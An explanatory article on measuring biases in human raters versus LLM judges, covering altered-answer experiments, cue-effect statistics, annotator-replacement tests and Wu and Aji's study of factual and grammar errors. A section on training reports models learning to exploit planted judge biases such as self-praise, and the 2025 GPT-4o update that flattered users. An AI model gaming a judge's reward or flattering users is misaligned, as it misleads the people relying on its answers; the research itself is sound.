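# Bias Experiments on Human Raters and LLM Judges Using the Same Material

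## Human raters, model judges and altered answers

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Until about 2023, people did most of this work. Both kinds of rater have biases. A confident tone, a list of references or an expert's name can change a verdict without making the answer better. To find out whether models share human biases, researchers change one feature of an answer, show the versions to both people and models, and compare how much the verdicts change.

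### Who does the rating

A program can't check a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation against an answer key, as it can a sum. Much of what people ask a chatbot for is like this, so a human or a model has to judge the answers.

Human judgments became central to chatbot training with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, to rank alternative answers to the same request. They used rankings on about 33,000 requests to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by predicting how much the contractors would like it. Then they trained the language model to write answers that scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside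 a model) to those of the older GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Contractors of this sort are one kind of human rater. Crowd workers are paid online raters without special knowledge of the subject, recruited through platforms such as Prolific. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, paid 505 of them $4 each for a session of about 26 minutes. Expert raters, such as doctors rating medical answers, have relevant training. Ordinary users also rate answers when they click a thumbs-up. These groups may well differ in their biases, since raters who cannot check a claim must judge mostly by how the answer looks.

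Models are replacing all of these raters, mainly because they are cheaper, but also because they are faster. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of one preference label, as of 2026, at $1 to more than $10 from a human and under a cent from a model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and reported that GPT-4, then the strongest model available, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That agreement rate doesn't measure how either kind of rater would respond to a fake reference. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds that people have trouble judging a system's work on tasks where it outperforms them.

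Model judges are still far from fully replacing human raters. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still write the benchmarks and supply the ground-truth labels. Lambert's book also gives a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. Experiments with altered answers test that rule one feature at a time.

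### Scores and choices

A rater can score one answer or choose between two. People usually score from 1 to 5, while model judges often use a wider scale. Under one prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge rates an answer's overall quality, including helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Raters choosing between two answers can also mark how strongly they prefer one. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point scales without ties, though developers commonly reduce these marks to a win or loss before training a reward model. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), also covers ranking whole lists, which is common in search. In any of these formats, the judge may or may not have a reference answer to compare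 against.

Separate scores and side-by-side comparisons can produce different results. Li and colleagues warn that a judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet prefer B when comparing them directly. Comparison picks up subtle differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, and the order of the answers can change the verdict, so careful researchers test each pair in both orders. Reward models avoid the order problem because, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, they score each answer separately and the higher score wins. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), preferences are mostly collected through comparisons, while single scores matter most for reward models and for grading against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A bias measured in one format may therefore be larger or smaller in the other.

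### From measuring to training

Developers use verdicts in two ways. One is to rank finished models. For example, visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two anonymous chatbots, and MT-bench uses a model to grade answers to 80 set questions. A judge that favors long answers will rank a wordy model too high, but this error doesn't change the model itself.

During training, the model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high scorers more likely. This cycle repeats hundreds of times or more, so the model becomes more likely to produce whatever reliably earns points, whether or not it makes an answer better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes how biased a judge is from what happens when "an optimizer is attached" to it.

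What happens is hard to observe in ordinary training, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the bias themselves. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The researchers used the score of an ordinary LLM judge in place of the unknown first term, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen feature. The four features tested were particular words, a set format, a blessing and self-praise. They trained a small model with each feature on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. The two scores began to diverge between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. On HealthBench, a set of medical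 questions, training without any bonus raised the model's result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, below its starting score. In the other two runs the model never learned to earn the bonus, perhaps because its answers hardly ever contained the feature. Training therefore doesn't always exploit a bias, and a natural bias may be weaker than this artificial bonus.

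Natural biases do, however, pass from judges to the models they train. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with various graders. One strict LLM judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. On questions absent from its training, the model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When rejections were random, and set so that the model said "I don't know" equally often overall, it refused to name 50%. The trained models also refused to name many capitals that their judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges shared the bias. Low noise therefore does little to make up for high bias, since random mistakes partly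 cancel out, while a model can learn a consistent mistake as a general rule.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, saw a similar split without planting any bias. When the training judge was a model that scored without reasoning first, the scores it gave rose while those from a stronger reference judge fell.

Human bias can also enter a model through the reward used in training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably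 amplified the shift. Going back to human raters would therefore not remove the problem of bias, so it matters which features of an answer influence each kind of rater, and by how much.

### One answer in four versions

In an invented example of the basic experiment, the question is why thunder comes after lightning, and the plain answer reads: "Light from the flash reaches you almost at once. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the thunder arrives about three seconds later for every kilometre of distance." The researchers then prepare altered versions of this answer.

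| Version | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Planted error | "Three seconds" becomes "thirty seconds" |
| Fake reference | "(Halvorsen and Reed, 2019)" follows the last sentence; no such paper exists |
| Author label | A line above the answer credits "a human expert in the field" |

The wording of the label comes from *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a study of how such lines affect LLM judges. A cue is any feature that the researchers add or change. An altered pair consists of the plain answer and one altered version, which are meant to differ only in the cue. Even in this example, though, the fake reference also makes the answer longer.

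A good rater should mark the answer down for the planted error but leave the score unchanged for the fake reference, so the mistake is failing to react to the first or reacting to the second. The right response to the author label is a little less clear, since someone who cannot check the physics might sensibly give an expert some credit.

Suppose the researchers have 100 questions like this one, each with a rival answer that stays the same across versions. For thunder, the rival answer is only that light is faster than sound. The researchers ask Dana, a crowd worker, to pick the more accurate and helpful of two answers. She judges 20 questions, five in each version, and never sees the same question twice, because anyone who saw the thunder answer both with and without its reference would soon guess what the study was about. For the thunder question, she happens to get the version with the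 reference, and she picks it over the rival without looking the reference up. Her choice alone doesn't show whether the reference swayed her, since she might have picked the plain answer too. The researchers can only detect the effect by comparing verdicts from different people. Twenty raters like Dana supply one verdict on every version of every question, 400 in all.

The model gets the same instructions and the same pairs of answers, but each pair is a separate request, so nothing carries over between them. The researchers can therefore show all four versions of the thunder answer to the same judge. The model picks the rival over the plain version, but picks the version with the reference over the rival. This change is visible within a single question, although a careful team would repeat the requests in case the model's verdict varies by chance.

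Suppose the human raters choose the plain version over the rival on 60 of the 100 questions, and the version with the fake reference on 68. The cue effect, the change in verdicts that the cue causes, is then 8 percentage points. If the model goes from 60 to 75, its cue effect is 15 points, nearly twice as large. Suppose also that the planted error lowers the human count from 60 to 55 and the model's from 60 to 20. With these made-up figures, the model is much better at catching mistakes but is also swayed more by the fake reference. A single bias score would hide both results.

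### Same material, or only the same idea

Researchers have used altered pairs for as long as they have used LLM judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list, to see whether judges would prefer the longer text. Only models judged the padded answers, though. Researchers have used three designs to compare models with people, some of which support stronger conclusions than others.

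In a joint experiment, people and models rate the same new material under the same conditions. Nahar and colleagues used comments on news articles, half of them containing a logical fallacy. They labeled the comments as written by a person, by an AI, or by one with help from the other, or named no author. Each of the 505 crowd workers rated 32 comments and saw the same label throughout. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the same comments on the same five-point scales, with the same instructions about the labels. Few differences in the setup could therefore explain a gap between people and models. The design also requires paying human raters, which cost about $2,000 in this case.

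A rerun avoids that expense by giving models the material from an older human experiment. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, had ten coders read 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos and classify their stance. The researchers attached party names to the statements at random and left some without one. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, later gave language models the same task. The material is the same, but the human judgments are years older than the models', and in this case they come from only ten people.

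A model that behaves like a human subject in a rerun may simply have recognised the experiment and supplied the expected behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that models' training text includes descriptions of the classic psychology experiments and their results. One remedy is to keep the structure of the experiment, change its surface content, and see how much of the effect remains.

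It is unclear how serious the problem is. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replications in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects. But the models' effects were often larger than the human ones, and some appeared where the original studies had found nothing, which memory of the published results would not explain.

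In the remaining design, one team tests people, another tests models, and a reader compares the results afterwards. For example, *The Judge Who Never Admits* measured how much author labels sway GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human results would have to come from another study, probably with different answers and labels, and perhaps with scores instead of choices. Two such studies can suggest that people and models are biased in the same direction, but they are poor evidence of which group is more biased, since the difference may come from the material. Only joint experiments and reruns give both groups the same material.

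## What it means to inherit, exceed or avoid a human bias

In the thunder example, the fake reference had a cue effect of 8 percentage points on people and 15 on the model. With only 100 questions, this difference is too small to show that the model exceeds the human bias. Even with more questions, part of the gap could come from people reading carelessly.

### A difference between two differences

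The formula for a cue effect is:

cue effect = share choosing the answer with the cue − share choosing the plain answer

The comparison between people and a model subtracts one cue effect from the other:

gap = model's cue effect − human cue effect

Here the gap is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. Statisticians call such a difference of differences an interaction, and researchers need to test it directly. A common mistake is to test each cue effect separately and conclude that the raters differ because only one effect is statistically significant. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics*, a paper on gene studies, illustrates this mistake with p-values of 0.009 and 0.011, which fall on opposite sides of a 0.01 threshold even though the evidence is almost equally strong.

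The shortcut fails in the thunder example too. If every verdict is independent, the 95% interval runs from −5 to 21 points for the human effect and from 2 to 28 for the model's, so only the model's excludes zero. But the interval for the gap between them runs from −11 to 25, so people could well be the more biased group. Measuring the gap to within 5 points would take roughly 1,400 verdicts on each version from each kind of rater. Because tests of interactions need such large samples, medical researchers sometimes use a significance threshold of 10% instead of 5%, though *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (2026) advises them to agree on the threshold in advance.

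Percentage points can mislead when the raters start from different places. A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both 5 points, but the second rater had only 10 points left to gain and gained half of them. The odds ratio takes this into account. If p₀ is the share choosing the plain answer and p₁ the share choosing the version with the cue, then:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

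An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 55% they are 1.22 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 1.2. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and at 95% they are 19 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 2.1.

The two measures can give opposite answers about who is more biased. Suppose a cue moves people from 50% to 58% and a model from 90% to 95%. People are more biased in points (8 against 5), but the model is more biased in odds ratios (2.1 against 1.4). *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes the same difficulty in medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Points are more useful to someone who will rely on the verdicts, since they show how many change. The odds ratio is fairer to a rater who starts close to 0% or 100%. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by picking rival answers that both kinds of rater find about equally hard to choose between, but they should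 publish all four shares regardless. Some studies use other units, such as Elo ratings (scores computed from wins and losses), but they still have to compare the two versions.

### Results that fit none of the three words

A model inherits a human bias if its cue effect has the same direction and a similar size, and avoids the bias if its effect is close to zero. Researchers have to set a margin for "similar" and "close". If the human effect is 8 points and the margin is 5, a model inherits the bias with any effect from 3 to 13 and avoids it with any effect from −5 to 5, so a model with an effect of 4 does both. With a margin of 2, the ranges shrink to 6 to 10 and −2 to 2 and no longer overlap, but a model with an effect of 4 falls in neither. That model has a weaker version of the human bias, and the simplest course is to report it that way. If the human effect is itself close to zero, there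 is no bias to inherit.

According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), researchers tend to report "human-like biases" without any figure that compares models with people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide a large difference. The study gave text versions of 13 psychology tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with human data. One was the Stroop task, where the word "red" may come with the color blue and the right answer is the color. A clash between word and color lowered human accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' average accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%. Both groups showed a Stroop effect, but the models' effect was about seven times as large.

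A model can also shift in the opposite direction from people. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered Pew Research Center survey questions in five ways known to shift people's answers. One was to reverse the order of the options, because people who fill in written surveys tend to pick from the top of the list. The researchers gave both versions to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. No model followed the human pattern on all five changes, and some moved significantly in the opposite direction. Such a model has not avoided the bias, because a fake reference that lowers an answer's score by 10 points distorts a ranking as much as one that raises it by 10.

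The same study found a bias that people don't seem to have. All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found not to affect people. "Exceeds" is a poor word for this because it suggests an exaggerated human habit. An experiment that uses only cues known to sway people would miss this kind of bias. But researchers shouldn't assume that people are immune without testing them. Tjuatja and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models did surprisingly well despite misleading instructions. The earlier team assumed that people could not do the same, then tested people and found that they could.

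Averaging across models can also hide a bias. If adding a fake reference to an answer makes one model choose it 12 percentage points more often and another 12 points less often, the average effect is zero, though neither model avoids the bias. Researchers should report each model separately, or at least count how many shift in each direction. For example, Hou and colleagues found that models in a memory task wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, and that this excess appeared in 39 of the 54 models. Opposite effects can also cancel within one model, such as when references help an answer about physics and hurt an answer about a breakup.

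### How to show that a model avoids a bias

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small, which researchers have often missed. Lakens (2017) reports in *Equivalence Tests* that by August 2016, 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant.

An equivalence test can rule out effects large enough to matter, though no test can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers first choose bounds, such as −5 and +5 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one against an effect of −5 or lower and one against an effect of +5 or higher. If they can reject both, they conclude that the effect lies within the bounds. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls between −5 and +5.

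The invented results below show why the sample matters. In the first three rows the model's choices rise by the same 2 points.

| Verdicts on each version | Plain answer | With cue | 90% interval for the effect | Conclusion with bounds of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 62% | −9 to 13 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 60% | 62% | −0.5 to 4.5 | Avoids the bias |
| 10,000 | 60% | 62% | 0.9 to 3.1 | Has a real effect, but one too small to matter |
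| 2,000 | 60% | 75% | 12.6 to 17.4 | Does not avoid the bias |

Judged by significance alone, the first two rows are alike, since neither effect differs significantly from zero. The model in the third row would count as biased, although its effect lies more safely within the bounds than the second model's.

The conclusion depends on the bounds, so researchers need to set them before they see the results. With bounds of ±10, a model with the full 8-point human bias could count as avoiding it. When theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has a good chance of detecting. This makes sense for a psychologist who can recruit only a limited number of participants, but it seems too lenient for a model judge, because extra verdicts cost little and a small but consistent bias can still shape a model trained on the judge's scores.

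Ruling out all but a very small bias in people takes many participants. In Lakens's figures for comparing two separate groups, 70 people per group give an 80% chance of ruling out differences larger than half a standard deviation, if the true difference is zero. Ruling out differences larger than a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,713 per group. It is therefore much easier to show that a model avoids a bias than to show that people do.

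### Careless people can look unbiased

Suppose half of the human answers are random guesses. People who read carefully choose the thunder answer 60% of the time without a reference and 80% of the time with one, a true effect of 20 points. Guessers choose it 50% of the time in both cases. The combined figures are 55% and 65%, so the experiment shows an effect of only 10 points. In general:

observed effect = (1 − share of guesses) × true effect

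A model that is as easily swayed as people, but reads every answer, would show the full 20-point bias. It would seem twice as biased as people only because it reads more consistently.

Even fairly careful people answer inconsistently. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues reran eight political science studies in which people chose between two profiles, such as two election candidates. After five choices, they repeated the first one with the left and right profiles swapped. People made the same choice only 77% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips, even though the researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 participants reported noticing a repeated question.

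The researchers use this repeat rate to estimate τ, the chance that an answer is the opposite of what the person really prefers:

repeat rate = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

true effect = observed effect / (1 − 2τ)

A random guess is wrong half the time, so when half of the answers are guesses, τ is 25% and the observed effect is half the true one, as in the thunder example. With a repeat rate of 75%, τ is about 15% and the observed effect is about 70% of the true one. If the observed human effect is 10 points, the corrected effect is then about 14. If the model's observed effect is 12 points and it always repeats its choices, its effect stays at 12, so the model seems more biased than people before the correction and less biased after it.

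The correction assumes that the cue doesn't change how often people answer against their own preference. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that the repeat rate depended on what the profiles contained, but it varied somewhat between studies and between kinds of people, so researchers need to measure it for each group of raters, including the model. The correction also misses consistent inattention. If Dana never reads the line above an answer, an author label there can't sway her, but she may still give the same verdict every time. Researchers can catch this by asking her at the end what the label said. A model can also repeat the same careless reading, so consistent answers don't show that it read carefully.

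The corrected figure is better for comparing how easily people and models are swayed, but a company that wants to know how biased its purchased labels will be needs the uncorrected figure, because it is buying the guesses too. The company should also account for how it combines the labels. If three raters judge independently and the bias raises each one's chance of choosing a given verdict from 55% to 65%, the chance that the majority chooses it rises from 57% to 72%, so the effect grows from 10 points to 14.

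### High agreement does not rule out bias

Researchers often decide whether a model can replace human raters by measuring how often the two agree, but agreement doesn't measure how much a cue, such as a fake reference, changes the verdicts of either. Suppose a model gives the same verdict as people on 95 of 100 answers, and only five of the 100 contain a fake reference. All five disagreements could be on those answers, or people and the model could agree on all five because the references fooled both.

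*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a careful version of the agreement approach, designed for at least three human raters and 50 to 100 examples. Suppose the raters are Dana, Ben and Carla. The test sets Dana aside and checks, for each answer, whether the model or Dana agrees better with Ben and Carla. If the model does at least as well as Dana on 80 of 100 answers, its "advantage probability" over her is 0.80. Dana's advantage probability over the model is calculated the same way, and the two can add up to more than 1 because ties count for both.

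The researchers then subtract 0.1 from Dana's figure if the raters are crowd workers, or 0.2 if they are experts, to reflect the higher cost of human work. They use a significance test to check whether the model's figure is higher than Dana's reduced figure. They repeat this with Ben and Carla in turn, and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

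Results differ widely from task to task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human ratings. With basic prompts, nearly all passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on MT-bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that when raters choose between categories, the best possible judge under its test always gives the majority's answer. If most raters fall for fake references, a judge that doesn't will therefore lose points. The test was not meant to detect such a bias, so passing it shouldn't count as evidence that a judge is free of it.

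A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It replaces one of three human ratings on each answer with the model's and checks whether the panel's agreement falls by more than a small margin. Unlike the older test, it works when different people have rated different answers. The researchers tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

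One dataset consisted of images with known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether passing the test went with being accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement with people can therefore be a good guide to accuracy when people are mostly right, as they were here (94% accuracy on average). But Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

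Pooling all the raters can also hide a model's failure on one group's ratings. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers drew raters from all participants, but three of the four failed when the researchers used only Latinx participants' ratings.

Some tests set a different standard. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether the model is statistically distinguishable from the human raters, so a model that made the panel more consistent could fail. Omar and colleagues would accept that model because they check only for a loss of agreement.

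Some direct evidence indicates that how closely a model matches people's answers is separate from whether it shares their biases. Tjuatja and colleagues scored each model on how closely its survey answers resembled those of the US public. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost the same score but reacted very differently to the altered questions. Researchers therefore have to change a cue to learn its effect.

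### When it is reasonable to follow a cue

Some cue effects reflect good reasoning. Suppose that answers by real experts are right 80% of the time and comparable unlabeled answers 50% of the time. Dana can't check the physics of thunder, so an expert label should raise her confidence in an answer from 50% to 80%. In the experiment, the researchers attached the label at random, so it is no evidence that the answer is right, but Dana has no way to know that.

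A label should shift a rater's estimate less if the rater can check the answer. Say the model has worked out that "thirty seconds" is wrong and gives the answer a 5% chance of being right, or odds of 1:19. For Dana, the label multiplied the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the model's odds should rise to 4:19, or about 17%. The same label justifies a change of 30 percentage points for Dana and 12 for the model. If both moved by 30 points, their cue effects would be equal, but only the model would have overreacted. Recent models often know more about a subject than crowd workers do, so "inherits" may understate the bias of a model with the same cue effect as people.

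Material with known answers can help separate bias from reasonable trust. Every task in *CogBias* (2026), a set of bias tests for models, has a computable correct answer, and most of the tests compare matched versions with and without the misleading element. Researchers can also find out which planted errors each rater catches without a label, then attach expert labels to the errors. If the label makes a rater accept an error they would otherwise have caught, it has done harm, even if trusting experts is generally sensible. Researchers can also tell all raters that the labels are random. Any remaining effect is hard to defend, though the warning may make people unusually suspicious.

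What should influence a judgment also depends on the instructions. A polite opening should make no difference if raters are asked only which answer is more accurate, but it probably should if they are asked which is more pleasant to read. A comparison between people and models is fair only if both judge by the same criterion.

### What identical text leaves different

People and models work under different conditions even when they read the same words. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, calls on developers to state how many people took part, how those people were recruited and how the human test differed from the AI test. Careful researchers can also reduce many of these differences.

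**Time and pay.** Dana may be tired, and she earns more per hour if she hurries. Neither applies to a model, but its developers can let it reason at length or make it answer at once, which is a little like giving it more or less time. Researchers can pay people for accuracy, keep sessions short, record how long people take, and run the model both with and without reasoning. Some differences remain even in good studies. Hou and colleagues list what they had to change for the models in each task. Several tasks had deadlines for people but not for models, and in a betting task people had wagered real sweets.

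**Memory.** A person who has just read four bad answers may be more generous to the fifth, or may begin to suspect that the references are fake. A model that gets each answer in a fresh request can do neither. Researchers can randomize the order to spread such effects evenly over the versions, and they can check whether people's first verdicts show the same cue effect as their later ones. They can also show the model a whole session in a single conversation, but then it has a perfect record to look back on. Hou and colleagues point out that their memory tasks do not measure the models' memory capacity, because earlier letters stayed visible to the models.

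The same instructions may affect people and models differently. People misread guidelines, and models may respond to small changes in wording that people ignore. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that two models passed its test on a set of summaries when the prompt included four worked examples, and none passed without them. Researchers should therefore give both groups the same instructions and examples, then repeat the model's part with several rewordings. If the cue effect is 15 points under one wording and 2 under another, the average is a poor estimate of either.

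*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses 100 answers from each model to every question. These repeated runs show how much one model's answers vary, but they aren't equivalent to 100 independent raters. If a researcher asks one model to judge ten answers 100 times each, the 1,000 verdicts still cover only ten answers and one model, and a confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 separate people will be far too narrow. Using more questions and more models addresses this problem. Hou and colleagues also account for the fact that related models tend to behave alike by calculating their intervals from repeated random samples of whole model families, such as all the Llama models together.

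Researchers often use a language model to write the answers or plant the errors. If the judge is a version of the same model, the style may be more familiar to it than to people, and it may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make. Researchers can have people write the changes, or use several unrelated models as writers and judges in every combination. If a cue effect appears only when the writer and judge are related, the cue alone doesn't explain it.

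A model may have seen the test material during training. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* names this as a possible problem for public datasets such as MT-bench. When researchers rerun a published experiment on a model, memory of the material can make the model look biased in the human way. It can also hide a bias, because a model that remembers the correct verdict may give it with or without the cue. New, unpublished material is the best protection, but if researchers have to reuse an old experiment, changing the surface content helps.

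## Factual errors and language errors

When human raters or LLM judges mishandle a planted factual error, they usually penalize it too little. It is less clear how much they should penalize bad grammar, which makes an answer harder to read but not less true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted both kinds of error in chatbot answers and had crowd workers, experts and two language models judge them.

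### Twelve answers to every question

The researchers started with 80 questions that another team had published for testing chatbots. They dropped mathematics, coding and estimation, which need special skills, and role-play and creative writing, which are partly a matter of taste. That left 40 questions for a general audience, such as how to deal with stress.

GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question. Six were about 100 words long. One of these was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had several minor factual errors and one had several major ones. The other two had correct facts but flawed English. GPT-4 was told to write one as an advanced learner would, with two or three small slips in grammar and spelling, and the other as an intermediate learner would, with five or more serious mistakes. The remaining six answers were of the same kinds but about 50 words long.

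GPT-4 also had to list and explain each error it had added. It didn't always follow the instructions, and some answers contained no errors, so the researchers read every answer and edited where necessary. The stress answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The version with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen.

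These are not strict altered pairs, because GPT-4 wrote each answer from scratch. For example, the correct answer about stress mentions support from friends and family, but the one with minor errors does not. Much of this variation should even out over 40 questions. GPT-4 might also favor its own text, so Wu and Aji added Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, as a second model judge.

Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairings, which gives 5,280 comparisons across 40 questions and both orders of presentation. Both models judged all of them, and so did a crowd of 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who averaged 14 comparisons each. The workers all had long records of approved tasks and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Experts cost more, so 20 of them judged a sample of only 200 comparisons. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking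 country, so their expertise was more in reading English than in checking facts. All raters could declare a tie.

### From Elo points to expected scores

Wu and Aji report their results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each kind of answer is a player, and each comparison is a game. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Before a game between A and B, their ratings predict a score for A:

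expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the game, A's rating changes:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (actual score − expected score)

If both players are rated 1,000, the expected score is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. The expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.64, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. The order of the games affects the final ratings, so the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the games shuffled.

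The table shows how far the correct 100-word answer finished ahead of six others, with its expected score against each in brackets.

| Opponent of the correct answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 (52%) | 25 (54%) | 67 (60%) | 55 (58%) |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 (58%) | 138 (69%) | 276 (83%) | 138 (69%) |
| Several major factual errors | 66 (59%) | 270 (83%) | 621 (97%) | 341 (88%) |
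| Advanced learner's English | 50 (57%) | 24 (53%) | 269 (82%) | 194 (75%) |
| Intermediate learner's English | 76 (61%) | 54 (58%) | 711 (98%) | 416 (92%) |
| Correct, but half as long | 121 (67%) | 133 (68%) | 386 (90%) | 268 (82%) |

Crowd raters barely distinguished correct answers from those with several major errors. Experts did much better, at about the level of Claude-1, and GPT-4 did best. The 2023 models also had trouble telling these answers apart, but less than the crowd did.

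The models penalized grammatical errors far more than the human raters did. GPT-4 rated answers in correct English 711 points above those in an intermediate learner's English, a gap more than nine times the crowd raters' and thirteen times the experts'. Its instructions asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and did not mention language.

This matters most when a judge compares a true but badly written answer with a fluent but wrong one. Based on the ratings, experts would give the true answer a score of 78% against a fluent one with several major errors. GPT-4 would give it only 37% and Claude-1 39%, while the crowd would be almost evenly split. GPT-4 was the best of the four at catching false claims, but it penalized bad grammar even more. A judge like this could mark down correct work by people writing in a second language.

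### Longer answers and first answers

All four groups preferred longer answers. The preference was strongest in GPT-4 and weakest in the experts when the researchers counted choices. The Elo ratings give a slightly different order. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, the long version was rated higher than the short one by 93 points with the crowd, 154 with experts, 259 with Claude-1 and 316 with GPT-4. Some of this preference is reasonable, because the instructions asked about level of detail and 100 words can hold more detail than 50.

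A preference for length over truth is harder to defend. GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors at 1,206 and short correct ones at 1,096, which gives the long answers an expected score of 65% against the short ones. Claude-1 and the crowd also rated the long answers higher, while the experts rated the two about equally. The crowd even rated long answers with several *major* errors above short correct ones, by 1,025 to 970. GPT-4 rated the short correct answers higher overall in this case, but in some individual comparisons it too chose the long answer with major errors, even when it had pointed out the errors in its written explanation.

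The crowd and both models also leaned towards the answer shown first, and the experts towards the one shown second. (Wu and Aji are inconsistent about the crowd, which their introduction calls almost unbiased.) The crowd and the models saw every pair in both orders, so this preference should largely cancel out in their ratings. It is less certain to do so for the experts, who saw only a sample.

### Ties and the small expert sample

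People declared more ties than the models did, which pulls their Elo ratings closer together. The crowd's ratings run from 921 to 1,091, and GPT-4's from 582 to 1,482. An expected score of 59% could come from 59 wins and 41 losses, or from 30 wins, 12 losses and 58 ties, so it doesn't mean that 59 out of 100 workers would choose the correct answer. The Elo ratings would be the same in both cases, even though workers often choose the wrong answer in the first and mostly see no difference in the second.

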